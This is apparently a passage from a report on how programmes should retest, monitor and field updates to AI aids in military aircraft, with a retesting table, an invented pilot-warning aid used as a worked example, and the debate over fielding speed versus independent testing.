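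Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates to arrive within hours or days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggested that specially qualified people might test them within operational units, because sending every update to a central facility would take too long in a war. These testers could run the recorded encounters overnight, but a new trial with pilots takes weeks. The programme therefore needs a rule for deciding which updates require a new trial.

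| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Outputs stay the same on all recorded encounters | System tests only |
| Reliability rises slightly, with a similar pattern of errors | System tests in every condition, and a briefing |
| Errors move from one condition to another | Pilots' predictions of where the aid will fail, and a short trial with seeded failures |
| The aid gives fewer false warnings but misses more traffic, or the reverse | A short trial covering both kinds of error |
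| The display, sound or wording changes | A trial of how pilots respond, even if the model is the same |
| The aid gains authority, or moves to a new aircraft or group of users | A full trial |

Programmes can reduce the burden by grouping changes that pilots will notice into occasional releases. An urgent fix may have to go out sooner, with a temporary restriction on using the system in any condition where it now performs worse.

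### What to monitor in service

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) gives a checklist for a programme's detailed requirements. The checklist includes procedures for monitoring a model's performance, deciding when to retrain it, swapping models and collecting users' feedback. A programme should add a procedure for monitoring how users' reliance changes, which the checklist omits.

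Overrides are easy to record, but they give a misleading record of the aid's errors. The National Academies committee notes that some developers of self-driving cars save data when the AI and the driver disagree. In the invented trial, recording only disagreements would omit the 38 errors that pilots accepted. The programme must therefore also take a random sample of encounters in which the pilot agreed with the aid, and check them against radar or another independent record of the traffic.

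Disengagement logs should record who or what disengaged the automation and why. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes cars whose automation disengages when it detects an inattentive driver. Counting those events as automation failures would be misleading, because the problem was the driver's inattention. The monitoring can also fail, because drivers can fool some steering-wheel sensors by placing an object on the wheel.

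A programme can detect drift in reliance by comparing pilots' behaviour with a baseline from their first months. Suppose they looked outside after 60% of the invented aid's warnings in those months. With 200 warnings a month and no change in behaviour, the monthly figure would usually fall between about 53% and 67%, or within a wider range if a few pilots received most of the warnings. A fall to 40% would deserve investigation. It might reflect over-reliance, or pilots might be flying more at night, when looking outside reveals less.

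The programme should decide in advance how it will respond to each warning sign. If pilots check the aid less often, it might give them a simulator session with a deliberately introduced failure. It might suspend use of the aid in any condition where pilots begin to accept more of its errors.

### The dispute over speed and independence

Supporters of faster fielding argue that slow testing is also dangerous. Shanahan warned that an AI system without regular updates would become outdated and that an adversary could corrupt it. Wallin worried that the Pentagon would get "bogged down in process" if it tested administrative tools and weapons the same way. CNAS also recommends broader test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since losing an uncrewed aircraft doesn't endanger a crew the way losing a crewed one does. This reasoning is weaker for an uncrewed wingman that flies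 close to crewed aircraft.

Others fear that moving faster will weaken independent testing. After the cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) called the office a safety net in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* and warned that it was losing many of its most experienced testers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop (*Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*) that the cuts signalled faster adoption of AI without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s.

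In December 2025, GAO reported that the Pentagon considered modernising testing crucial to fielding capabilities faster but needed to update its policies. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the operational test office, still described its mission as providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Whether a smaller office can do this for AI-enabled aircraft depends partly on how early it sees the programmes' plans.

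Much of what CNAS proposes is compatible with independent testing. Testers and operators can join a programme early, share its simulation tools and help choose its metrics without giving the developer control over the final judgement. Shanahan supports faster updates but warned that competition with China could lead the military to cut testing short.

It is harder to settle whether a commander should be able to field a system before independent testing is complete. The National Academies committee heard an argument that some systems may perform so well that leaders will have to take that risk. Releasing the invented aid early for use in clear air would be reasonable if it had passed testing in those conditions, it reliably turned itself off in haze and the squadron could withdraw it quickly. Commanders should wait for independent testing before fielding an agent that takes control near other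 aircraft, because its first serious failure in service could be fatal. If a commander fields it sooner in an emergency, the approval should name the person who accepted the risk, list the untested conditions and expire on a fixed date.
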